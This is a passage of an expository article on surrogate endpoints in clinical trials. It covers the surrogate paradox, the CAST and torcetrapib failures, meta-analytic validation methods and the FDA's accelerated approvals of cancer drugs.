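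Confounding can also mislead investigators about the direction of a treatment's effect. Suppose that in the trial with robust and frail patients, the surrogate has no effect on survival, which is 0.8 for robust patients and 0.2 for frail ones. In the placebo arm, survival is 0.725 among patients with a good surrogate and 0.35 among those with a poor one, because robust patients are more likely to have a good surrogate. The drug raises the share of patients with a good surrogate by 20 percentage points, so an analyst who relies on the gap in survival would forecast a gain of 7.5 points. Improving the surrogate actually adds nothing to survival, so the drug would be harmful if a side effect caused even one extra death per 100 patients.

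The drug can also do harm through the surrogate. If a good surrogate value lowered everyone's chance of survival by 10 points, placebo patients who had one would still survive more often than those without one (0.625 against 0.35). The drug would lower overall survival from 0.46 to 0.44, but the analyst would forecast a gain of 5.5 points. This is a paradox only in the looser sense, since the surrogate is associated with better outcomes but doesn't cause them.

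The paradox can also arise with no side effects and no confounding, if the treatment changes the surrogate in the wrong people:

| | Treatment changes S by | Each unit of S changes Y by | Treatment changes Y by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| The other half | −1 | +4 | −4 |
| Average | +1 | +1.5 | −3.5 |

Treatment raises S on average, and S helps on average, yet every patient ends up worse off. Even an experiment that set S at random would not warn the investigators, because it would correctly find that a unit of S adds 1.5 on average. Their mistake would be to multiply the two averages. If a is the treatment's effect on a person's surrogate and b is the effect of one unit of the surrogate on that person's outcome, then

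E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is negative when the treatment raises S most in the people whom S helps least. Here it is −5, so the forecast effect on Y is +1.5 but the actual effect is −3.5. The example also satisfies Frangakis and Rubin's causal necessity, since the treatment changes Y only by changing S. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how a streaming service could have the same problem if a change greatly increased engagement among subscribers who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduced it among those likely to leave.

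### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case in medicine concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the lower chambers may then contract before they have filled. This is called a ventricular premature beat. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the reason for treating these beats was that they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone restores a normal one. Heart attack survivors who had premature beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the beats, so it seemed likely that they would save lives.

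The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982. According to Veeva's *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*, a copy of the trial's registry record, the pilot compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients and was too small to show any effect on deaths. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had about 100 patients. At the death rates the main trial later found, three or four patients would have died on placebo and about eight on a harmful drug, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

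The main trial, CAST, started in 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to see whether any of the drugs suppressed the beats. By 30 March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 (75%) of them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients were then randomised to active drug or placebo, so the investigators had already shown that treatment improved the surrogate in each of them.

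After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. A later count, with complete data on 1,498 patients, broke the deaths down by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
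|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart-related causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but those deaths rose more than deaths from other causes. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that survival one year after randomisation was 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo.

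Moricizine had not shown the same excess of deaths, so the investigators continued with it alone in a second stage, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the protocol to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, for example by accepting only people who had had a heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier. This stage also ended early. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that patients on moricizine had more deaths and more non-fatal cardiac arrests than patients on placebo, even though the drug suppressed their premature beats.

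The best explanation is that encainide and flecainide harmed patients directly. Randomisation leaves little doubt that the drugs caused the extra deaths, but how they did so is less clear. Non-fatal arrhythmias, new heart attacks and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs seem to have made such episodes more deadly rather than more frequent. That would also fit the number of deaths from shock after a new heart attack, which was 11 on the drugs and 3 on placebo. The investigators who analysed these deaths concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

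Confounding probably contributed to the original mistake. A badly damaged heart may both produce more premature beats and be more likely to fail, even if the beats themselves are harmless. CAST cannot show whether the beats themselves do harm, because it measured only the drugs' net effect, which was about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients. The drugs' direct harm would be 4.8 deaths per 100 if suppressing the beats saved nobody, and 6.8 if it saved two patients in every 100. Differences between patients are a less likely explanation, since the investigators had excluded anyone whose beats the drugs failed to suppress.

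The CAST results also apply to a narrower group than people often assume. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving flecainide to people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors also avoided the drug in many other heart conditions without direct evidence. CAST shows that suppressing premature beats was a misleading surrogate for these drugs in the patients it studied, but not what the drugs do to people with different heart disease.

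### Why Fleming and DeMets expected surrogates to fail

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) examines why promising surrogates had so often misled investigators, with CAST as one of its main examples. It traces the failures to the biology of the disease and the drug. A surrogate may be a by-product of the disease, so that changing it does nothing for the patient. The disease may also harm patients in several ways, and if the drug blocks only the one that the surrogate measures, the benefit will be smaller than expected.

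A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. Fleming and DeMets cite trials of interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells fail to kill bacteria. Researchers had expected the drug to improve the cells' ability to kill bacteria in laboratory tests. The tests showed no detectable change, but serious infections fell by about 70%. If the investigators had relied on the surrogate, they would have abandoned an effective drug.

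Fleming and DeMets thought the most likely problem was that a drug would affect patients in unintended ways unrelated to the disease. Research on the disease cannot reveal these effects, because they depend on the drug. They therefore recommended using surrogates in early trials, which test whether a drug is active enough to justify a large study. They wanted the large study to measure the clinical outcome unless investigators had already rigorously validated the surrogate.

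Their list overlaps with VanderWeele's but omits the case in which the treatment changes the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on it. This problem is statistical and can arise even when the investigators are right about the biology.

### Torcetrapib

Ten years later the drug torcetrapib failed in a similar way, and researchers still disagree about why. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles, which help clog arteries. Genetic studies seemed to support blocking CETP. *Unravelling HDL* notes that people with gene variants that reduce CETP activity have a lower risk of cardiovascular disease. But these people have both more HDL cholesterol and less LDL cholesterol, so the studies could not show which difference accounted for the lower risk.

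The decisive trial, ILLUMINATE, randomised 15,067 people who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. Both surrogates improved on torcetrapib. HDL cholesterol rose by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, and LDL cholesterol fell by nearly 25%. But the trial ended early, on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because patients on torcetrapib were doing worse. Their rate of cardiovascular events was 25% higher. In absolute terms, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, about 12 more patients per 1,000 had a cardiovascular event and about 4 more per 1,000 died.

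Many researchers blame the deaths on side effects unrelated to cholesterol. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of drug development, attributes them to higher blood pressure, altered blood salts and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium. There is good evidence that these effects were independent of CETP, since torcetrapib also raises blood pressure in rats, which lack the protein. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that in another trial, of 900 people with inherited high cholesterol, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 52% and systolic pressure by 2.8 mmHg but did not slow the thickening of neck arteries.

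*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects cannot fully explain why patients on torcetrapib did worse. By its calculation, the change in LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and the change in HDL by 75%. To cancel those benefits and still leave patients 25% worse off, side effects would have had to raise mortality by about 125%, which the paper considers highly unlikely. This arithmetic is crude because it adds percentages and treats the 25% rise in cardiovascular events as a rise in deaths. More importantly, the expected 75% benefit from HDL comes from comparing people with naturally high and low levels, so confounding may have inflated it. The argument is therefore good evidence that raising HDL did not bring the forecast benefit, but it does little to show that torcetrapib had no harmful side effects.

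Later drugs of the same type support this reading. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without torcetrapib's side effects, but neither reduced cardiovascular events. For a third drug, anacetrapib, a trial of about 30,000 people published in 2017 found 9% fewer major coronary events, so *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* is too harsh in counting it as another failure. However, anacetrapib also lowers LDL cholesterol, which could account for the benefit.

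Two of VanderWeele's explanations probably apply to torcetrapib. Much of the link between HDL and heart disease seems to come from confounding, so raising HDL gave little or no benefit to offset the drug's direct harm. We can be confident that the drug had harmful effects unrelated to CETP, but less confident that the known ones explain all the extra events. In ILLUMINATE, systolic pressure rose by about 5 mmHg. A fall of that size cut strokes by 13% in the pooled blood-pressure trials, so the rise alone probably does not account for 25% more cardiovascular events.

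### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen and colleagues proposed that investigators look for a "consistent surrogate", one with which the paradox cannot occur. Their conditions, like those of several later papers, assume that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Another set of conditions, which goes back to Wang and Taylor (2002), allows a direct effect as long as it isn't harmful. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a compact version. For a randomised trial in which higher values of S and Y are better, it amounts to this:

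1. In each arm, P(Y > y | S = s) increases with s. People with a better surrogate have better outcomes.
2. P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s. Whatever threshold we choose, at least as large a share of treated people as of untreated people exceeds it.
3. P(Y > y | S = s, Z = 1) ≥ P(Y > y | S = s, Z = 0) for every s. Among people with the same surrogate value, those on treatment do no worse.

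To see why these conditions are enough, we can turn the placebo arm into the treatment arm in two steps. First, we give the placebo arm the treatment arm's distribution of S but keep the placebo arm's outcomes at each value of S. Average outcomes cannot get worse, because S shifts upwards and people with higher S do better. Then we replace the outcomes at each value of S with those of the treatment arm. Average outcomes cannot get worse in this step either, because treated people do no worse than untreated people with the same S.

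The toxic drug in the first example violates the last condition, because patients with a good surrogate value have a 65% chance of survival on the drug and 80% on placebo. The example in which treatment harms everyone can violate the second condition. If all patients would have the same value of S without treatment, treatment lowers S for half of them, even though it raises the average. It is therefore not enough to show that a drug improves the surrogate on average.

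A surrogate can fail these conditions without the paradox occurring. In the original trial with robust and frail patients, the drug raised overall survival even though patients on it did worse than placebo patients with the same surrogate value. A failed condition is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the drug is harmful.

Investigators can check all three conditions in a large trial that records both S and Y, but such a trial already shows whether the drug helps. They need protection in the next trial, which records only S, where they can compare the distributions of S but cannot see whether treated people do worse at the same value of S. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that checking the conditions in one study protects the next only if, within each arm, the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same in both studies. It considers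 this unlikely. The assumption is especially doubtful for a new drug, which may have new side effects. For example, results from an older, safer antiarrhythmic drug could have met every condition without revealing anything about flecainide, one of the drugs tested in CAST.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria that are testable because they involve only observed data. They are also almost necessary, meaning that much weaker criteria could not exclude the paradox using the same data.

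More recent work tries to estimate how likely the paradox is rather than rule it out. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* examines how much the relation between S and Y could differ from that in an earlier study before the effect reversed direction. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) draws on several earlier studies and generates many possible curves relating S to Y to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new study. This probability is more useful than a yes-or-no condition that nobody can verify, but it depends on which curves the analyst considers plausible. If none of the earlier drugs was toxic in the way the new one is, the estimate may be too low.

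A treatment can harm some patients even when the estimate of its average effect is correct. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues (2021) that bounds the share of people whose surrogate improves while their outcome gets worse. A trial can usually give only a range for this share, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment.

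## Validating a surrogate across many trials, and how regulators use the result

Investigators measure the trial-level association by comparing treatment effects across many trials. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues set out the standard method, which does not rely on Prentice's surrogacy assumption. Technology companies now run a very similar regression on past A/B tests.

### The two-stage method

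The analyst needs records of individual patients from several randomised trials. In the first stage, the analyst fits two equations to each trial i, where j stands for a patient:

S_ij = m_i + α_i Z_ij + e_ij

Y_ij = n_i + β_i Z_ij + f_ij

Here m_i and n_i are the averages in the control arm, α_i is the treatment effect on the surrogate, and β_i is the treatment effect on the outcome. The terms e_ij and f_ij are the differences between a patient's values and the averages for that patient's arm. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between e and f. It is high if patients who do better on the surrogate than others in their arm also do better on the outcome.

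In the second stage each trial becomes a single point, and the analyst fits a line through the points:

β_i = λ₀ + λ₁ α_i + u_i

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i that the line accounts for, or 1 − Var(u)/Var(β). An R² of 1 means we can predict the effect on the outcome exactly from the effect on the surrogate, and an R² of 0 means a straight line doesn't help us predict it. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues first proposed fitting everything in one large model, but Weir and Taylor report that the computation was burdensome and that the two-stage version was preferable.

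Cancer trials usually measure the time until an event, so their treatment effects are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.70 for death means that at any given moment patients on the drug die at 70% of the rate in the control arm. Analysts use the logarithms of the hazard ratios in the second-stage regression. At the individual level, they often report a rank correlation or an odds ratio instead of an R².

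An invented example shows how much the two levels can differ. Five trials each test a different cancer drug, and every trial is large enough that chance can be ignored. The surrogate is a clear scan at six months, and the outcome is survival to five years. In every control arm, 20% of patients have a clear scan. Of these patients, 90% survive, compared with 40% of the rest, so overall survival is 50%.

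| Trial | Clear scan on drug | Effect on S (points) | Survival on drug with clear scan | Survival on drug without | Survival on drug, all patients | Effect on Y (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | +5 | 89.5% | 39.5% | 52% | +2 |
| B | 30% | +10 | 85% | 35% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 35% | +15 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 55% | +5 |
| D | 40% | +20 | 79% | 29% | 49% | −1 |
| E | 45% | +25 | 81.5% | 31.5% | 54% | +4 |

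In both arms of all five trials, survival is 50 percentage points higher among patients with a clear scan, and their odds of surviving are at least nine times as high. A doctor could use the scan to tell patients their likely outcome. But the trial-level R² is only 0.03. The fitted line has a slope of 0.06, so a drug that gives 10 more patients in every 100 a clear scan is predicted to save less than one extra life. An analyst who relied on the 50-point gap would have predicted five. For drug D, the analyst would have predicted a 10-point gain in survival, but the drug actually lowered survival by one point.

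If a clear scan had caused the better survival, and the drugs had affected survival in no other way, their effects on survival would have been 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5 points, and the trial-level R² would have been 1. The gap between patients with and without a clear scan would still be 50 points, so we cannot distinguish the two situations from the individual-level figures.

Side effects and hidden common causes can both produce this pattern. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) add a third explanation, arguably the most important in their view, which is that doctors see the surrogate and act on it. If a patient's tumour has not responded, the doctor may prescribe a more aggressive treatment next. Patients on a drug with a low response rate are then more likely to get the aggressive treatment, and they may end up surviving as long as patients on a drug with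 a high response rate. This can hide the trial-level association even when the first drug's whole effect on survival occurs through the surrogate.

### Why analysts must model the error in each trial

Real trials give only estimates of α_i and β_i, and the errors in the two estimates are related because they come from the same patients. If we write the estimates with hats, then

Cov(α̂, β̂) = Cov(α, β) + Cov(error in α̂, error in β̂)

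An ordinary regression of the estimated treatment effects on the final outcome against the estimated effects on the surrogate doesn't separate the relationship between the true effects from the correlation between their estimation errors. Correlated errors can therefore create an association where none exists, and independent errors make a real one look weaker.

Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by simulation in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*. Their surrogate is the reduction in late-stage cancers, and their outcome is the reduction in cancer deaths. In one simulation, screening has no effect on either. Each trial has 20,000 people per arm, of whom about 400 develop late-stage cancer and about 320 die of cancer, 300 of them after a late-stage diagnosis. By chance, one arm will often have about 7% fewer late-stage cancers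 than the other, and that arm will tend to have fewer deaths too.

Ten such trials contain no information about whether reducing late-stage cancer prevents deaths. Yet the association was statistically significant in 94% of simulated sets of trials, with an average regression slope of 0.93. An investigator would have concluded that cutting late-stage cancers by 10% cuts deaths by about 9%.

Larger trials reduce the bias. In simulations where screening affected both late-stage cancer and deaths, but the two effects were unrelated, the average slope was 0.46 with 20,000 people per arm and 0.12 with 100,000. Giving larger trials more weight in the regression does not solve the problem, and would have changed nothing here because the trials in each simulation were the same size. The analyst has to estimate how uncertain each trial's two effects are and how correlated their errors are, and then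 fit the line to the unknown true effects.

These results undermine an earlier claim about ovarian cancer screening. Other researchers had regressed estimated reductions in deaths on estimated reductions in late-stage cancer, found a slope of 1.16, and concluded that late-stage cancer might be a suitable endpoint. Long and colleagues reassessed the same kind of evidence, accounting for uncertainty, and concluded that the completed trials provide little support for or against that endpoint.

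Modelling the estimation error is often impossible with the trials available. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* (Sternberg, Squifflet and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 1,075 patients from nine trials of chemotherapy after surgery. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Its rank correlation with overall survival was 0.89 across patients. At the trial level, a regression weighted by the number of deaths gave an R² of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.00. Allowing for estimation error raised the R² to 0.89 but widened the interval to 0 to 1, the full possible range.

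These trials had between 49 and 284 patients each, so most of the differences between their results could be noise. The adjusted analysis is compatible with disease-free survival being a useless surrogate, so it does not justify Sternberg and colleagues' description of it as moderate to strong. They had better evidence for survival without distant metastases, which had an adjusted R² of 0.98 (interval 0.47 to 1.00).

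### The surrogate threshold effect

Even with a precise R², an investigator does not know what to conclude from the next trial. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) review two objections to relying on R² in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*. First, no real surrogate has an R² of 1, and there is no obvious threshold below 1 for a good enough surrogate. Second, unless R² is 1, the prediction for a new trial stays uncertain however many patients enrol, whereas a large enough trial can measure the outcome itself to any desired precision.

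In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts an effect on the outcome distinguishable from zero. If a new trial finds an effect s on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the outcome is λ₀ + λ₁s, with a 95% prediction interval around it. The threshold is the value of s at which one end of that interval is zero.

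The bladder cancer trials give an example. Sternberg and colleagues' fitted line is

ln(HR for death) = 0.057 + 0.708 × ln(HR for recurrence or death)

Suppose a new trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.70 for recurrence or death. Its logarithm is −0.357, so the right-hand side comes to −0.196. The predicted hazard ratio for death is then 0.82, which means the new treatment should cut the death rate by about 18%.

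A Spanish trial that was not in the analysis shows how uncertain such a prediction is. Its hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 0.38, so the line predicts a hazard ratio for death of 0.53, with a prediction interval from 0.34 to 0.83. The actual hazard ratio for death was also 0.38, inside the interval. On the logarithmic scale, the interval extends about 0.45 on each side of the prediction. If it were equally wide everywhere, its upper edge would reach "no effect" when the predicted logarithm is −0.45. Solving 0.057 + 0.708x = −0.45 gives x = −0.716, a hazard ratio for recurrence or death of about 0.49. In a new trial of similar size, the treatment would therefore have to roughly halve the rate of recurrence or death before anyone could confidently predict longer survival.

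Sternberg and colleagues' own thresholds range from 0.46 for a relatively small trial to 0.66 for a large one. The hypothetical result of 0.70 therefore doesn't meet the threshold even in a large trial, although most oncologists would regard a 30% reduction in recurrence or death as a success. The thresholds for survival without distant metastases are easier to meet, ranging from 0.61 to 0.77.

Analysts define thresholds in different ways, so the numbers can't always be compared directly. *Disease-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival in adjuvant trials*, a meta-analysis of 20 trials in pancreatic cancer, reports a trial-level R² of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.96. This threshold is less lenient than it looks next to the bladder cancer thresholds, because a new trial meets it only if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below 0.96. The bladder cancer thresholds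 apply to the estimate itself.

### A good and a poor surrogate in breast cancer

Breast cancer research has produced both a successful validation and a well-known failure. The success concerns HER2-positive tumours, which carry large amounts of a growth-promoting protein called HER2. Buyse and other researchers pooled eight trials of drugs that block this protein, given after surgery to 21,480 patients. The failure concerns pathological complete response, which means that a pathologist finds no remaining invasive cancer in the tissue removed after a course of drugs given before surgery. Patricia Cortazar and colleagues tested it in 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Buyse and colleagues set the two results side by side:

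| | Disease-free survival | Pathological complete response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | overall survival | survival without recurrence or a similar event |
| Trials | 8 | 12 |
| Patients | 21,480 | 11,955 |
| Individual-level association | correlation 0.90 | hazard ratio 0.44 |
| Trial-level R² (95% interval) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |

Women with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events, so a complete response is a useful prognostic sign. But drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more recurrences.

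Researchers have disputed how much the poor result proves. The 12 trials mixed several types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments, and 12 data points are few for a regression. If the relation between response and recurrence differs between tumour types, pooling them could hide a good surrogate in one type. The response may therefore still be useful in some settings. But these objections do not justify some researchers' argument that the individual-level association is enough to accept the response as a surrogate.

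The good result also has weaknesses. The R² of 0.85 comes from an analysis that left out one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also has a built-in advantage as a surrogate, because a death without an earlier recurrence counts as an event for both the surrogate and the outcome. Still, a trial that uses disease-free survival could report in roughly half the time. In these patients, it takes about six years for 20% to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

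### Validation holds for one disease and one kind of treatment

The regression describes only the treatments in the trials used to fit it. In ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer with 1,744 patients, progression-free survival (the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies) had a trial-level R² of 0.98 for overall survival. At the time, patients whose cancer had progressed had only fluorouracil-based treatments left to try. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of treatments that work after progression. Survival now depends more on what happens after the first drug fails, and progression-free survival provides little information about that.

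The bladder cancer equation has a similar limitation. All nine trials ran between 1980 and 2014 and tested chemotherapy that included cisplatin. Since then, the immunotherapies nivolumab and pembrolizumab have lengthened disease-free survival in bladder cancer, but the equation may not predict their effect on overall survival.

How well a surrogate works depends on the disease and the drug. One example is minimal residual disease, a measurement used in blood cancers. After treatment, a laboratory searches the patient's bone marrow or blood for remaining cancer cells that routine tests would miss. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the marrow, doctors usually call a patient negative if the test finds fewer than one cancer cell per 100,000 cells.

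The results in myeloma are fairly consistent. *EVIDENCE meta-analysis* (Landgren, Prior and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight trials with 4,907 newly diagnosed patients and found a trial-level R² for progression-free survival of 0.67 with one method and 0.84 with another. *Minimal Residual Disease-Based End Point for Accelerated Assessment of Clinical Trials* (Shi, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) required patients to have a complete response as well as a negative test for minimal residual disease, and found values from 0.61 to 0.70 in 11 trials with 4,773 patients. *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 0.71 across 20 treatment comparisons, below the 0.8 set in advance for a strong association. This last analysis weighted the trials but did not model estimation error, so the true figure could be lower or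 higher.

Progression-free survival is itself a stand-in for how long patients live. Ren and colleagues' R² for overall survival was just under 0.6. Among newly diagnosed patients fit enough for a stem-cell transplant, it was 0.13, though this was based on only five comparisons. These patients live for many years after their first treatment and receive several more, which probably weakens the link between the marker and overall survival. OncLive (2026) reports the same contrast across 12 trials in relapsed myeloma, which supported the marker as a surrogate for progression-free survival but not for overall survival.

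In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of white blood cells, the same kind of test gives a different result. Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that patients with detectable disease had 3.67 times the hazard of progression or death, yet the trial-level R² was 0.06. In their letter *Measurable residual disease is not a universally reliable surrogate for progression-free survival*, which shares its title with the article it criticises, Simon and Al-Sawaf (2026) object to the mixture of treatments. Some of the trials tested drugs taken for a fixed period to clear the disease. Others tested inhibitors of the enzyme BTK, such as ibrutinib, which patients take continuously and which can control the disease for years without eliminating it. In one trial arm, the test result determined how long treatment lasted, so the surrogate was part of the treatment.

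Their criticism of the pooled figure is persuasive, since a single line cannot describe both kinds of drug. But the criticism also supports Wang and colleagues' main conclusion that the surrogate's value depends on the context. *Surrogate Endpoints in CLL* likewise reports that residual disease was informative under older chemotherapy combined with antibodies, lost much of its value when ibrutinib arrived, and regained it with venetoclax, which doctors can give for a limited time. Any surrogate may need validating again when a new class of drug appears, which is also when companies most want to use it.

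### The FDA's categories and accelerated approval

The FDA sorts surrogate endpoints into three categories by strength of evidence. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit has strong support from biology or studies of patients, but not enough trial data to confirm the prediction. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

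A drug's effect on a validated surrogate can support traditional FDA approval, but an effect on a reasonably likely surrogate can support only accelerated approval. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for serious conditions without adequate treatments. The company may then sell the drug but must run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. If those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

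The FDA does not require a particular R² for the middle category. It accepts pathological complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval, despite the trial-level R² of 0.03, and asks for evidence on long-term outcomes before granting full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous in terms of surrogacy but tenable for clinical practice, since doctors use the response to choose a patient's next treatment. But its use in choosing treatment is a weak reason to approve a drug.

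Sometimes there are no trials to put into a regression. Group B streptococcus, a bacterium, can kill newborns, but it causes invasive disease in only about 1 to 3 of every 1,000, so a vaccine trial with that outcome would have to be very large. In *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap*, Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2024) report that nobody has run one. FDA advisers concluded in 2018 that the level of a particular antibody was reasonably likely to predict protection. They relied on observational studies in which babies with more of the antibody in their cord blood had less disease. Those studies covered unvaccinated people, so a later check on vaccinated babies is essential.

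Public bodies that pay for drugs may ask for more than regulators do. According to Weir and Taylor, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, wants companies to provide evidence for the link between the surrogate and the outcome, and to quantify the uncertainty in that link. Under methodological guidance for the institute, a patient-level association is not enough by itself, particularly if it comes from a single trial.

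Confirmatory trials have often been late. A US law from December 2022 allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said it would generally expect the trial to have a realistic completion date and to have started enrolling patients. A trial that has already enrolled patients is harder to delay. Recruitment can also become difficult once a drug is on sale, because patients may prefer to take the drug rather than risk being assigned to the control arm.

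### Iberdomide and the first myeloma approval based on residual disease

In April 2024, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that minimal residual disease is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit in myeloma, and the agency later issued draft guidance on its use. On 13 August 2026, the FDA granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, a tablet for relapsed myeloma, for use with two older drugs. Blood Cancer United, a US charity, calls the decision the first use of this faster approach.

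The main endpoint was whether a patient reached, at any time, a complete response with no detectable residual disease. According to the FDA (2026), 41% of 207 patients on the iberdomide combination did, compared with 21% of 213 patients on a standard combination. The odds of this response were therefore about 2.6 times as high with the iberdomide combination.

In three of the earlier comparisons that Ren and colleagues collected, the odds ratios for the surrogate were between about 2.3 and 2.6, and the new treatments reduced the rate of progression or death by 17%, 42% and 49%. The comparisons involved different drugs and patient groups, so they do not define a proper prediction interval. But they show that the benefit can vary widely when the effects on the surrogate are almost the same, even with a trial-level R² of 0.71.

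Shah, Miandad and colleagues (2026), in *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, give another reason for caution. A negative test counted whenever it occurred, and patients stayed on iberdomide until their disease progressed, whereas patients in the control arm stopped one of their drugs, bortezomib, after eight cycles. Patients who are treated for longer have more time to reach a deep response. They think the gap between the arms is too wide for longer treatment to explain all of it. They also stress that nobody has yet shown that the combination lengthens life or delays progression. The trial is still following its 939 patients for both outcomes.

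### How often accelerated approvals have helped patients

Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. In the fullest recent audit, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), Naci, Shahzad and colleagues examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, received the drugs during early access. Early access ended when the FDA granted regular approval, when the approval was withdrawn, or at the end of 2020.

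| What later happened to the use for which patients took the drug | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| The FDA converted it to regular approval | 79.9% |
| It was withdrawn | 17.0% |
| It remained under accelerated approval | 3.1% |
| Trials showed longer overall survival (overlaps with the rows above) | 45.3% |

Four in five patients thus took a drug for a use whose benefit the FDA later judged to be confirmed, but fewer than half took one for a use shown to prolong life. Much of the difference arises because confirmatory trials do not have to measure survival. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogate endpoints for both the original decision and the confirmation. The FDA may approve a drug because it shrinks tumours and later treat its benefit as "verified" because it delays their growth.

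The results look less favourable when counted by approved use instead of by patient, partly because doctors prescribe the most successful drugs to many more people. Among cancer uses approved between 1992 and 2017 for which the FDA considered the benefit verified, the drugs had improved overall survival in only 20%. Of the accelerated approvals for cancer granted between 2013 and 2023, 22% were later withdrawn because evidence of benefit was lacking.

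Supporters of accelerated approval can point to the years of life gained through earlier access, which Naci and colleagues estimate at 76,164 between 2012 and 2022, an average of about five months for each patient who took one of the drugs. Supporters also cite imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia and reached patients sooner through this route. If the FDA had always waited for survival data, some patients would have died before an effective drug became available.

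However, three uses account for 68% of those years of life: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That figure ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. More than 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn and whose benefit was never confirmed. These patients bore the side effects, and some may have passed up other treatments.

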